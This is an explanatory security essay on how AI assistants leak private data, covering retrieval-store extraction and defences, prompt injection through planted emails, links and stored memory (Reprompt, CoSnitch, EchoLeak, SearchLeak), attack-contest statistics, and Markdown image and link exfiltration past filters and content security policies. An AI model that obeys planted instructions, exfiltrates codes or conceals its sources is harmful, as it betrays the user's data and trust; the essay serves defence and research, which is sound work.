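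Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged none of the questions and answers from the attack by He and colleagues when they gave it the full record. It is designed to detect overtly unsafe content, and the exchanges resembled ordinary instructions and replies. A judge given the department's confidentiality rules would probably do better, but the rules would need to define how much of a past enquiry a useful answer may reveal. For example, it is helpful to tell a user that other staff have had the same request refused, but adding that one of them was in the Leeds payroll team and was refused in May may identify someone.

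### Planted markers

Xie and colleagues avoid judging content. Their system, CanaryRAG, relies on canaries, marker strings that have no meaning and should never appear in a normal answer. It works as follows:

1. After the search, the application inserts random markers into the retrieved passages.
2. As the model writes, the application holds back each short stretch of text until it has checked it together with the next, because a marker may straddle the two.
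3. If a marker appears, the model is copying its sources, and the application stops the answer.
4. A parallel run gives the model a modified version of the question that requires it to output the marker. If the user has told the model to leave markers out or disguise them, that instruction affects this run too, and the missing marker exposes the attempt.

The fourth step is clever because an attacker who knows about the markers has to pass two opposite tests with one question. Xie and colleagues report that attackers recovered substantially less than under earlier defences, with a negligible effect on speed. However, the operator pays for a second run of the model on each question.

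Both tests let through a paraphrased answer to an ordinary question, because the answer contains no marker and the parallel run produces one as it should. Xie and colleagues accept this. They aim to prevent systematic reconstruction of a store, and they advise against putting highly confidential material in any retrieval system. By that advice, the salary table should not be in the all-staff assistant's store.

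### Facts spread over several answers

Most of these filters check each answer separately, so a user can still extract a secret in pieces. Suppose an enquiry mentions a colleague's salary, and an employee knows that it lies within a range £128,000 wide. Asking whether the salary is above the midpoint halves the range, so seven such questions narrow it to £1,000, because 2⁷ is 128. If the assistant answers them, none of its replies contains a salary, a copied phrase or a marker. A judge that checks the whole conversation might detect the pattern, but the employee could ask the questions in separate conversations over a week.

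Limiting how many questions each user can ask restricts how much they can accumulate, and works best against bulk copying. If each question retrieves ten passages, an attacker needs at least 100 questions to see all 1,000 documents in a store, and in practice many more, because searches keep returning documents already seen. He and colleagues' attack recovered between 18.9% and 29.7% of the store after 100 questions with the defensive instruction in place. At 20 questions a day, the 300 questions behind their final figures would take one user 15 days, which gives somebody time to notice, though several people working together would need less time.

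The same limit barely affects small secrets. A membership test takes 30 questions or as few as five, and the salary takes seven.

Developers can also limit how much text each question retrieves by returning only passages that closely match it. Qi, Sahu and colleagues found that requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 cut retrieval almost to zero for nearly all the attacks, but also made the search miss many passages needed to answer legitimate questions.

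### Differential privacy

Differential privacy takes a different approach. It limits how much any one document can affect the answers, so it doesn't need to recognise a secret in them. Let D be the store and D′ the same store with one document removed. Let M be the procedure that produces an answer, including some deliberate randomness, and let S be any set of possible answers. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of stores and every S,

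Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In words, adding or removing one document can make any kind of answer at most e^ε times more likely, apart from a small allowance δ. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, at ε = 1 it is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000. Since S can be any set of answers, the guarantee covers paraphrases, translations and encodings alike.

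Differential privacy also limits membership inference. If the manager tries to find out whether the harassment enquiry exists, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) when δ is zero. This limit is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.9999 at ε = 10.

Voting is one way to meet the guarantee, as Zhang (2026) describes in a survey, *From One Query to Many*. The application divides the retrieved documents into groups and runs the model separately on each. Each run produces one vote for the next word of the answer, and the application adds noise before picking the winner. Each document is in only one group, so it can change only one vote.

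If 50 past enquiries support the same advice, it still appears in the answer despite the noise. A detail from a single enquiry has only one vote, so it is normally left out. This protects the colleague with debts, but it would also leave out the start date of the new parental leave rules if only one document gave it. Differential privacy therefore suits a store of many similar records, such as past enquiries or medical dialogues, much better than it suits Ana's own assistant, which she mostly asks about particular files.

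### Spending the privacy budget

The guarantee weakens with each additional answer. If one answer satisfies it at ε, the standard bound for T answers is Tε. For one hundred answers at ε = 10, the bound is 1,000, and a limit of e^1,000 is too large to be useful in practice.

Wu and colleagues reduce the total by giving each document its own budget. A question uses the budgets of only those documents relevant enough to pass a threshold, and the application stops using a document once its budget is gone. If each document can serve M questions and each question uses ε of its budget, the total stays at Mε however many questions people ask. In their main experiments M was 1, so each document was removed from the search after helping with one question.

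Zhang, a co-author of that study, has calculated that with M at 1, a document relevant to 1% of questions has an even chance of surviving about 70 questions. For a document relevant to a quarter of questions, the figure is fewer than three. In Ana's company, the enquiries that most people need would vanish first.

Another approach is to use the budget once, to generate an artificial set of documents with the same general content, and then answer every question from that set. Further questions use no more of the budget, but the answers will lack any detail that the artificial set leaves out.

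The measured accuracy is modest. Wu and colleagues tested three small models on sets of 100 factual questions. With a total budget of 10, their methods mostly answered better than the same models without retrieval. Counting every answer in full against the budget required a total above 1,000 to do as well. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) includes results for smaller budgets, using the old model GPT-2 on the Enron emails. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. GPT-2 scored 3.31 alone and 2.87 with ordinary retrieval. A voting method scored 42.17 with a budget of ε = 1, 4.22 at ε = 5 and 2.96 at ε = 10, so at the two smaller budgets GPT-2 did better without any documents. A repeated-query attack found 13 leaks with ordinary retrieval and none with the voting method at any of the three budgets.

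Researchers often test at ε = 10. Zhang attributes this choice to usefulness and found no justification for it based on real deployments. At that budget, the AUC of the 30-question membership attack in Wu and colleagues' test fell from about 0.6 to about 0.5. The guarantee permits an AUC as high as 0.99995, so the result shows that one attack failed on one store, but a better attack might still succeed.

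The guarantee also applies to each document rather than each person, so if an employee has sent in 20 enquiries, each protected at ε = 10, the general bound for that employee is 200. It also doesn't allow the assistant to show its sources. An enquiry that is not in the store can never appear as a source, so by the formula, one that is in the store may appear with probability at most δ, whatever the value of ε. Ana's department would have to choose between this guarantee and letting staff see the past enquiries behind an answer.

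## How hostile instructions reach the model, and how far filters stop them

To steal Ana's sign-in code through her assistant, an outsider must first get instructions into the model's context. The instructions can arrive in a planted document, a link with a prepared prompt, or the memory that some assistants keep between conversations.

### Getting planted text retrieved

A planted email does nothing until a search returns it, and for that it has to rank above other passages in the store. Many earlier experiments skipped this step and put the hostile text straight into the context. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested the retrieval step in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. They used 11 public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and 100 ordinary questions for each. For every question, they added one hostile text to the collection and checked whether it was among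 the five passages closest to the question.

A text containing only the attacker's instructions was never among the top five documents retrieved. With five to ten extra tokens, chosen by an automated search to move the text's vector closer to the question's, it reached the top five almost every time in seven of the collections. The harder collections took about 15 tokens, and the success rate there was typically above 80%. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the attack failed more often where several genuine documents already matched the question very closely. All eight embedding models were vulnerable on the one collection used to compare them, and the search cost as little as $0.21 per question.

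The unaltered text was unrelated to any of the questions, which makes the "never" result less reassuring. A stranger's email to Ana about parental leave would start much closer to a question on that subject. In a second experiment, on a real Enron mailbox, including the expected question in the hostile email was enough to put the email in the top five results every time for three of four attack types. One of those attacks made GPT-4o send a phishing link to all the user's contacts in more than 90% of trials, without running any code. The paper's best-known result, the theft of server credentials in up to 80% of trials, required agents that could run programs.

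The near-perfect rates probably overstate the risk to a commercial product. The attacker has to guess both the question and the embedding model, and text tuned on a small Qwen model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues also didn't test searches that combine vectors with keywords, or that use a second model to re-sort the results. But questions to a personnel department are easy to guess, and an attacker can send more than one email. Rewording the user's question before the search did little to stop the attack, because the attacker could tune the text against several rewordings at once.

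### Links and stored memory

An attacker can bypass the search by putting a prompt in a link. The data-security company Varonis found two such attacks on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack in which the victim clicks a genuine Microsoft link that contains a prompt. Copilot ran the prompt as soon as the page loaded. A safeguard removed sensitive data from the web addresses Copilot requested, but it covered only the first request. When Varonis had Copilot request the same address twice, the safeguard removed a test phrase the first time and let it through the second time. Copilot also followed instructions on the pages it fetched, so the attacker's server could answer each request with the next instruction. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed what the attacker was after, and the exchange continued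 even if the victim closed the tab. The flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft had fixed it by late January 2026.

Varonis had reported another attack in December 2025, and Microsoft did not ship the fix until 18 August 2026. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three failures:

- **The link.** An ordinary prepared link now only filled in the prompt and waited for the user to press Enter. An undocumented setting in the link removed the wait. The researchers learned about the setting from Copilot, whose explanations of why a prompt couldn't run by itself mentioned it.
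- **The fetch tool.** The prompt could search the apps the user had connected, such as Gmail and Google Drive, and put what it found into the address of a page request. In one test Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. Nothing stopped private text from leaving in a request to an outside server.
- **The memory.** When a user asked for a summary of a web page with hidden instructions, Copilot saved the attacker's text to its permanent memory and returned a normal-looking summary.

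Stored text of this kind enters later conversations until the user finds and deletes it, and changing a password doesn't remove it. It also undermines the separation of trusted and untrusted sources. If Ana asked about a web page on Monday and about salaries in a new conversation on Tuesday, the page's instructions would still be in the context. An application could prevent this by not saving anything from a conversation that has included outside text, but it would then lose some things the user wanted it to remember.

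Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* gives CoSnitch a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and lists no exploitation. Varonis saw no sign of exploitation either.

### Classifiers, markings and training

An injection classifier is a model that reads incoming text and flags likely attacks so that the application can block them. Ordinary work email makes this difficult because it is full of harmless instructions, such as "Please send the signed form to payroll by Friday", and an attacker can write in the same style. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of messages, a user who gets 60 a day will miss about three genuine ones. Classifiers also miss attacks. EchoLeak got past one, and according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), they usually miss fully developed attacks because spotting one is as hard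 as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Another defence, called spotlighting, marks the untrusted text. The application puts random delimiters around the retrieved emails, replaces the spaces between words with a short random string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way.

Developers can also train the model to ignore embedded instructions. They show it many attacks and reward it for continuing with the user's task. Some train it to follow an explicit ranking in which system instructions outrank the user's messages and retrieved text has no authority.

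In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation of why markings and training fall short. They measured how models internally represent the source of each piece of text, and found that this depended more on the text's style than on its label. Models represented text that sounded like a user as the user's, even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This is only a correlation, but when the researchers rewrote the planted text in a related attack in a neutral style, keeping the argument the same, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

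### A contest on an email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a public contest on a simulated email assistant much like Ana's. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts. Each attempt was an email meant to make the assistant send a message the user had not asked for. In the hardest task, the message also had to include a profit forecast from somebody else's email. Participants knew how the defences worked and learned which steps each attempt had completed, but could not see the assistant's answers.

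In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 attempts (less than 1%) succeeded. The defences missed 180,000 of the emails, but only 4% of those made the assistant use its email tool, compared with 19% of the emails the defences caught. Disguising an attack seems to make it less effective, which is a good reason to combine a detector with a model that resists hostile instructions.

The success rate per team was much higher.

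| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded at the hardest task | Average attempts before a team's first success, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – |
| TaskTracker, which looks for a change of task in a model's internal activity | 44.0% | 159 |
| Judge model | 31.8% | 506 |
| All of these together | 16.6% | – |

The percentages are for GPT-4o mini. When the organisers later replayed the first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool, the judge model detected 99.4% of them. Nearly a third of the teams still got past the judge model in the hardest task because they could keep trying. The text classifier, one of Microsoft's production systems, detected 60% of the same first-phase attacks and 42.5% of those from the second phase.

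The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase, and nobody beat GPT-4o mini with all of them switched on. They made several changes at once, including revising the classifier and the judge's prompt and adding a blocklist of earlier attacks, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

The contest attacks also worked on models that were not in the contest. They succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 22.8% against GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, had failed less than 5% of the time on older benchmarks but failed against 32% of the contest attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the contest techniques, without revising them. Of these, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

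### Attackers who revise

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The success rate against spotlighting rose from as low as 1% with a standard set of attacks to above 95%, and against Meta SecAlign it rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four classifiers failed more than 90% of the time, and the other failed 71% of the time. MELON, a defence that runs the assistant a second time on a dummy task and compares the actions from the two runs, failed 76% of the time, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. The team also ran a contest in which over 500 human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

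These rates were measured with a stronger attacker than the stranger who emails Ana. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power, and their automated attack on the classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after each try. The stranger gets no such feedback from Ana's assistant. But if her company uses a commercial product, the stranger can open an account, test emails on it, and send Ana only the version that worked. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers worth having because they are easy to deploy and block unsophisticated attacks.

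### Results for 2026 models

Newer models resist hostile instructions much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a contest run by the security firm Gray Swan AI, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129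 test scenarios.

In OpenAI's own tests from August, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 3.77% of indirect attacks, which hide instructions in retrieved content, and about 0.05% of direct attacks, which a user types, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On these two sets of attacks, the indirect ones were about 75 times as likely to work.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, even though Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 on the Gray Swan benchmark, so the ranking evidently depends on the test.

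### What a run of failed attacks proves

If a company tries 300 independent attacks on its assistant and all fail, it can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. This is because, if each attack has probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p is about 0.01. The 95% upper bound after n failed attacks is about 3/n. For the 129 browser scenarios, it is about 2.3% if each counts as one trial.

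A rate of 1% is not low if the attacker can keep trying. The probability of at least one success in 200 attempts is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

The company would need about 11,700 failed attacks in a row to show with 95% confidence that the chance of any of 200 attempts succeeding is at most 5%.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attempts are neither, which sometimes helps the defender. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Similarly, Opus 5's 0.2% would give 3.0% over 15 independent attempts, but the measured figure was 2.0%. Some scenarios are probably much harder to attack than others,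 so repeated attempts at a hard one keep failing.

An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption in the other direction, because each failure suggests what to change and the success rate can rise from one attempt to the next. A test made up of old attacks is therefore not a random sample of the attacks to come. Rahman and Kim ran 200 trials of ten plainly worded kinds of attack on GPT-4o, and none leaked the secret, which put the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate at 1.9%. They then reworded the same request to look like a routine technical step, and two of the new versions worked in every trial. Five paraphrases of one of these versions had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. An attacker who tried three of the five would succeed about 96% of the time. The 1.9% limit applies only to the attacks in the original test.

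Adapting an attack can also be difficult. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 versions from scratch around new pretexts, and none worked in 130 trials. The ChatGPT product, as opposed to the bare model, also resisted attack in all 48 valid trials. But a working attack is easy to copy. In the Gray Swan contest, some strategies transferred to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several model families.

### Whether to assume the model can be fooled

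The usual security advice is that controls on outgoing data should work even when an attacker has fooled the model. OpenAI agrees, although it also says that most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the model refuse. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing. Rahman and Kim's results also support controlling outgoing data. Their reworded attacks succeeded on GPT-4o in 40% of trials overall, but an allow-list of destinations stopped all of them, because it checks where the data is going, however persuasive the request. The allow-list also blocks legitimate requests to any site not on it.

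Cutting an assistant off from most of the web makes it less useful, which is the best argument for sometimes leaving it connected. If 1,000 employees each receive one hostile email and 0.2% of the attacks succeed, the company should expect two leaks. If the assistant can read only the staff handbook and the canteen menus, those leaks would do almost no harm, less than the restriction would. Few attackers would make hundreds of attempts to get a handbook, and those who did would leave hundreds of flagged emails that somebody could notice.

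Monitoring offers less protection when the data is valuable. An attacker who has rehearsed on another account may need only one email, so there are no failed attempts to detect. Varonis says CoSnitch's outgoing requests looked the same as those Copilot makes whenever it summarises a page. An attacker can use a stolen sign-in code within minutes, so an alert an hour later comes too late. Leaks would also tend to come in bursts, because an email that works on one employee's assistant will probably work on a colleague's. An average of two leaks per campaign could mean none in most campaigns and hundreds in one.

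Falling attack success rates and monitoring may therefore be enough for a fixed collection of documents that the company could almost publish. Ana's mailbox is different because something valuable, such as a sign-in code, can arrive at any time. At a 0.2% success rate, about one hostile email in 500 would still succeed against her assistant, and only the controls on outgoing data could then keep the code from leaking.

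## Images and links that send data when an answer is displayed

Suppose a stranger's email has tricked Ana's assistant into including her sign-in code in an answer. The stranger doesn't have the code yet, because the answer is only on Ana's screen. The code leaks when her browser, while turning the answer into a web page, sends the stranger's server a request that contains it.

### How a picture carries data out

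Most assistants write their answers in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text. For example, a few punctuation marks around a web address insert a picture. The application converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, and the browser then requests each picture from its address.

The request contains the picture's full address, including any code that planted instructions have made the model put there. Web servers normally log the addresses that browsers request, so the stranger only has to read the log. The server doesn't need to hold a picture. In a demonstration in Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, the request reached the researchers' server even though no picture appeared in the chat. A web address can usually hold at least a couple of thousand characters, so one picture's address has plenty of room for the code, and several could carry the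 salary table.

A link leaks the code only if Ana clicks it, so the leak is less certain, but not unlikely. A link's visible text can differ from its address, and somebody who has just asked about parental leave has a good reason to click "Read the full policy".

### The first reports and fixes

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported the image leak to Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2023. SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* reports that Roman Samoilenko had independently found it in ChatGPT. In Rehberger's test of Bing Chat, a comment or advertisement on a web page was enough to take over the conversation. The assistant responded normally for two turns, then inserted an image that sent out a secret from the same page.

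Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June 2023 that it had fixed Bing Chat. Judging by Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, the fix relied at least partly on a Content Security Policy (CSP), a rule sent with a web page that limits which sites the browser may load the page's images and other resources from. The policy allowed images from four Bing addresses.

Anthropic took two weeks to fix the same flaw in Claude after Rehberger reported it in July 2023. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* reports that Claude stopped loading pictures until the user clicked "Show Image". An attack using an image then required the user to click, as an attack using a link does.

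OpenAI at first declined to fix the leak in ChatGPT. In December 2023 it made the web version check with an OpenAI server that a picture's address was safe before loading the picture. The iPhone app had no such check at the time. The check also let some pictures through. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger tested 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them loaded. Choosing one of nine pictures conveys about three bits, so a sequence of seven could in principle carry a six-digit code. In practice this is harder, because browsers reuse saved copies of repeated pictures and requests can arrive out of order.

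Rehberger later found other ways to bypass the check. OpenAI strengthened it around August 2025. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes the new rule as a large improvement that still lets small amounts of data through.

### EchoLeak

By January 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot had a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links and images from answers, and a content security policy (CSP). The security start-up Aim Security spent about three months studying how Copilot worked and found a way past all three defenses. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

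The attack started with an email from outside the company. Aim Security made the email very long and repeated the same instructions under different headings, including staff onboarding and leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve it. If the search step divides a long email into passages, each heading gives the email another chance to match a question. Ana's question about parental leave would have been a good match for the heading on leave of absence.

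The classifier should have blocked the email before the model read it. It failed because the instructions seemed addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI.

The filter on links should then have removed the attacker's address from the answer. Markdown allows two ways of writing a link. The address can come straight after the link's text, or it can come separately, like a footnote:

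```
[leave policy](ADDRESS)

[leave policy][policy]
[policy]: ADDRESS
```

Copilot's filter removed the first form but not the second, and the program that displayed the answer rendered both. This gave Aim Security a working one-click attack.

The third layer removed images, but its filter also missed the footnote form of Markdown images. The browser would then try to contact the attacker's server without the user clicking anything.

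The CSP stopped that request because the attacker's server was not on the list of approved sites. But the copy of the list that Ravia published has 29 different entries, 11 of which cover every site under a domain. Aim Security looked for an approved service that would itself request any address it received. A SharePoint feature did this only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Microsoft Teams service did it without that condition. The browser sent the private data to Teams, as the CSP allowed, and Teams passed it to the attacker.

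The email also included a request that its recipient never refer to it, and Copilot did not cite the email as a source. Ana might have seen a broken image, but nothing that connected it to the email.

Four layers failed, but two of them, link removal and picture removal, failed because of the same mistake, and Ravia counts three vulnerabilities in the main chain. A filter that read Markdown the same way as the display program would have stopped both the link and the picture, even after the classifier missed the email. A stricter CSP would have stopped only the picture, because its rule for pictures doesn't apply to links that users click.

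*EchoLeak* compares eight defences without testing them and predicts that four would prevent the zero-click leak: lists of permitted or forbidden addresses, a strict content security policy (CSP), an image server that accepts only addresses the application has signed, and human approval for outside content. It predicts that the leak would get past the other four, which include marking outside text as untrusted and monitoring outgoing data. These predictions fit what happened, since the controls on the browser's request mattered most.

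Microsoft's first fix, in April 2025, was not enough. The company found further problems in May, and Aim Security delayed publication until Microsoft had dealt with them (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

### SearchLeak

A year later, Varonis extracted data from the same product through a different combination of failures, described in *SearchLeak* (2026). Like Reprompt, the attack began with a click on a genuine Microsoft link containing a prepared prompt. The link opened Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, meetings and files.

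The prompt told Copilot to find an email in the victim's mailbox and put its subject line into an image's address. This could have exposed Ana's sign-in code, because automated security emails often include the code in the subject line. The code might have remained valid for several more minutes, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

Copilot had a sanitiser, a program that removes or neutralises links, pictures and other markup in an answer. It wrapped the answer in a code block, which makes a browser show markup as text instead of acting on it. If the sanitiser had run in time, the browser would have displayed the picture's address without requesting the picture.

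But the sanitiser ran only after Copilot had finished writing. Like most assistants, Copilot streams its answers, so the browser displays each piece as it arrives. Any HTML in the answer was therefore live on the page until the answer was complete. Suppose an answer takes eight seconds to write and the picture appears after one second. The browser requests the picture immediately, and that request sends out the subject line. When the answer is complete, the sanitiser turns the picture into harmless text and the page looks safe, but the data has already been sent.

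Varonis calls this a race condition, meaning the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first. The timing strongly favored the attacker, because a browser normally sends a request within a fraction of a second, and the attacker could give it more time by asking for a long answer after the picture.

The CSP still prevented the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly. But it allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address it receives, so Bing sent the subject line to the attacker. The list Ravia published in 2025 already included every site under Bing's domain, so closing the Teams route after EchoLeak would not have closed this one.

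| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim had to do | Use Copilot as usual | Click one link |
| When Microsoft fixed it | May 2025 | By 4 June 2026 |
| When the discoverers published | 11 June 2025 | 15 June 2026 |
| Microsoft's severity score, out of 10 | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| US National Vulnerability Database score | 7.5 | 7.5 or 6.5 (reports differ) |
| Known exploitation | None | None |

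Microsoft fixed both flaws on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. The EchoLeak scores in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) differ partly because Microsoft's score treats the damage as spreading beyond the vulnerable component and the database's score does not. For SearchLeak, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw "critical" but scores it only 6.5, which takes the click into account. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives the database's score as 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes, and Files* attributes the database's score to the assumption that no click was necessary, but The Next Web found a score of 6.5 from both Microsoft and the database. Either attack could have taken Ana's sign-in code, regardless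 of their scores.

No exploitation is known, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because victims would have noticed very little. Microsoft was better placed to check, since it runs Teams and Bing and could presumably search their logs for such requests.

### Why sanitisers let things through

Developers wrote most sanitisers to stop scripts, small programs that an attacker hides in a web page to run in someone else's browser, and a picture is harmless by that standard. DOMPurify, a popular sanitiser, protects against script attacks by default, according to its documentation, but control over which outside resources a page loads is an extra that developers can add.

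Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes how a hidden comment could make GitLab Duo, an assistant for programmers, leak private source code through its answers, until GitLab fixed the flaw. According to TechRepublic's *GitLab Vulnerability ‘Highlights the Double-Edged Nature of AI Assistants’*, Duo passed its answers through DOMPurify, but DOMPurify let image elements through. Its default settings are meant to allow them.

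A sanitiser can also read the markup differently from the browser. HTML allows comments, which the browser doesn't display. A comment normally opens with `<!--` and closes with `-->`. Consider this line:

```
<!-->Leave policy-->
```

Under the current HTML standard, the first five characters are a complete, empty comment, so a browser displays "Leave policy" and a stray arrow. Some older software treats those characters as only the start of a comment and keeps looking for the end. A sanitiser built on that software therefore treats the whole line as a comment and finds nothing to remove. If the line contained an image instead of the two words, the browser would load it.

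*Opinions are like bugs* (2023) traced one such disagreement to comment-handling code from 2000, when the HTML standard was unclear on this case. SonarSource's *Sanitize Client-Side* found that most PHP sanitisers had a similar weakness. In *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024), researchers generated hard-to-parse HTML and tested it on 11 server-side sanitisers written in five programming languages. They automatically bypassed all but two. All 11 also removed some harmless content. The study was about script attacks, but the same flaws can let images through.

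EchoLeak's footnote links were a simpler case of the same problem. Adding the footnote form to the filter would have stopped that attack, but the filter and the display program would still have parsed the text separately and could have interpreted other text differently.

### Displaying an answer safely

The safest arrangement is to read the answer once, keep only what the application has decided to allow, and build the page from that. In order, an application should:

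1. **Parse the whole structure.** A parser works out which parts of the answer are headings, lists, links and pictures. The application should make its decisions from the parser's output instead of searching the raw text for suspicious patterns. Then both ways of writing a link produce the same link element, and one rule covers them.

2. **Render only permitted elements.** Paragraphs, headings, lists, tables and bold text are enough for most answers. The application drops everything else, including HTML that the model writes directly. If the developers forget about some unusual element, it doesn't appear, whereas a list of forbidden elements would let it through.

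3. **Finish the check before anything reaches the page.** With a streamed answer, the application has to check each part before the browser displays it.

4. **Block outside pictures.** The application can show pictures from its own storage and replace the rest with their captions. A "Show Image" button is weaker, because a curious user will click it.

5. **Show the full address of every outside link.** Ana can then see that "Read the full policy" leads to a site she has never heard of.

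6. **Set a strict CSP.** If any of the earlier steps fails, the browser can still refuse to load the picture.

The third step can happen while the answer is still arriving. Chrome for Developers' *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (2025) recommends checking all the text received so far each time a new piece arrives, because dangerous markup can be split between two pieces. If the sanitiser removes anything, the application should stop displaying the answer. The guidance also recommends a parser that holds back text until its meaning is clear. For instance, a lone asterisk could start a list item, italic text or bold text. Footnote links are hard to handle this way because the address may not arrive until the end of the answer, so the simplest solution is not to support them.

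Chrome's sample code defends well against scripts but can let outside pictures through, because it runs DOMPurify before converting the Markdown. A picture written in Markdown is still plain text when DOMPurify checks it. DOMPurify's documentation warns that changing the markup after sanitising can easily undo the protection. Developers who copy the sample therefore also need to add a rule against outside pictures to the Markdown converter.

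Even when sanitising is done in the right order, the markup may be parsed twice, because many sanitisers return cleaned-up text that the browser then parses again. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* warns that the second result can differ from the first. Browser makers designed the Sanitizer API to avoid this by sanitising and inserting the markup in one operation, and Chrome for Developers recommends the API where the browser supports it.

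Researchers disagree about where the check should run. Rehberger suggested putting ChatGPT's check on the server so that it would protect every version of the app. SonarSource argues for sanitising in the user's browser, because each browser may read the markup differently from the server. An application can get most of both benefits if the server parses the answer and sends a list of permitted elements, such as "heading" or "paragraph", with their text. Each app then draws those elements directly, without interpreting any markup. This takes more work than sending HTML, especially for a company with separate web, desktop and phone apps.

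Showing a link's address also has limits, because a six-digit code at the end looks like a document number. Ana would have to judge the link by its site, and many people won't check it. For links to retrieved documents, the application can avoid the problem by having the model give only a source number, then adding the address from its own index. A stranger might still influence which source the model cites, but could not attach Ana's code to the address.

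### CSP as a second barrier

A CSP has separate rules for different kinds of resources. For example, `img-src 'self'` lets a page load pictures only from its own site. The browser applies this rule before it sends a request, so the rule works even if the sanitiser runs late or parses the answer incorrectly. It would have blocked the pictures in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, because Teams and Bing are on different domains from Copilot's page.

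The rule for pictures doesn't cover style sheets, which can also trigger requests, so *EchoLeak* recommends blocking every kind of resource by default and allowing only the sites the application needs. It also advises against allowing a whole domain. A company might allow all SharePoint sites so that its own pictures load, but other SharePoint customers, including an attacker, have sites under the same domain.

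Even a strict Content Security Policy (CSP) protects only pages that a browser displays. A phone app that displays the answer with its own software needs separate restrictions. A CSP also can't control what an approved site does with the data it receives.

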